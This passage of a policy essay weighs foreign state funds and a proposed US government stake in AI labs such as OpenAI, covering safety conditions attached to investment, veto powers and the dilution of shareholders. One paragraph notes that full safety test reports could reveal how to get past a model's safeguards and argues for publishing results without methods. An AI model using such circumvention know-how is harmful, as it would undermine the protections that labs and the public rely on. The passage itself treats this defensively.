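Some people would object to these plans even if they worked. Several of the largest investors belong to governments that their own citizens can't vote out, and Americans didn't elect any of them. A state with influence over a lab might ask it to develop AI faster, help with surveillance or share a dangerous capability. Information could also reach a third country through an investor. G42, the Abu Dhabi company, said it had sold its Chinese holdings, but it reportedly transferred them to Lunate, a fund overseen by the sheikh who chairs both G42 and MGX.

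Leicht also objects that Americans would rightly be offended if safety advocates used foreign governments to regulate American companies without persuading American voters. This objection applies to a state fund from a democracy such as Canada as much as to a Qatari one.

The best reply is that the designs would give a fund different amounts of power. A fund that receives a quarterly safety report can't order anyone to change a model. A veto over releases would let it do so, and the fund could use the veto to block a security fix as easily as a dangerous product. Conditional tranches fall in between. A contract that specifies exactly what the evaluator must do prevents the fund from adding demands later, but the fund has much more power if it can decide for itself whether it is satisfied.

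Sharing test information can also be dangerous, because a full report might explain how to get past a model's safeguards or show a government which weapons the model could help to build. A report for investors should therefore give the results without the methods. Publishing it would also ensure that no government learns more from it than the public does. Limiting the funds to published reports wouldn't remove the kind of soft power that Amodei worried Gulf money would bring, but it would keep the safety condition from adding to it.

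The US government may also become a shareholder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a share in the gains from AI. The paper dates from 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The better-known figure, a 5% stake for the government, comes from a Financial Times report on private talks, which The Irish Times carried on 2 July as *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026).

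Sam Altman had talked to President Trump and two cabinet members about giving the US government a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. Google, Meta and Anthropic would also contribute shares under the plan, but none had said it would. OpenAI declined to comment. The OpenAI stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The government would pay nothing for the shares but would probably need Congress's permission to hold them, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026).

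Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would require AI companies to give a public fund 50% of their voting shares. This would give the government a large say in how the companies were run, whereas OpenAI's proposal is mainly about sharing profits. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* describes an intermediate option, in which governments take small non-voting stakes in labs that benefit from public contracts, energy or computing power. Japan or Canada could try the same with a lab that wanted their help to build a data centre.

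Owning shares could make the US government a less careful regulator. If a public fund held 5% of OpenAI for the government and a safety order cut the company's value by 10%, the fund would lose about $4 billion. Giving the government that stake would also cost existing shareholders money. If OpenAI issued new shares for this purpose, an investor with 13%, such as SoftBank, would be left with about 12.4%, a loss of about $5.5 billion at the March valuation.
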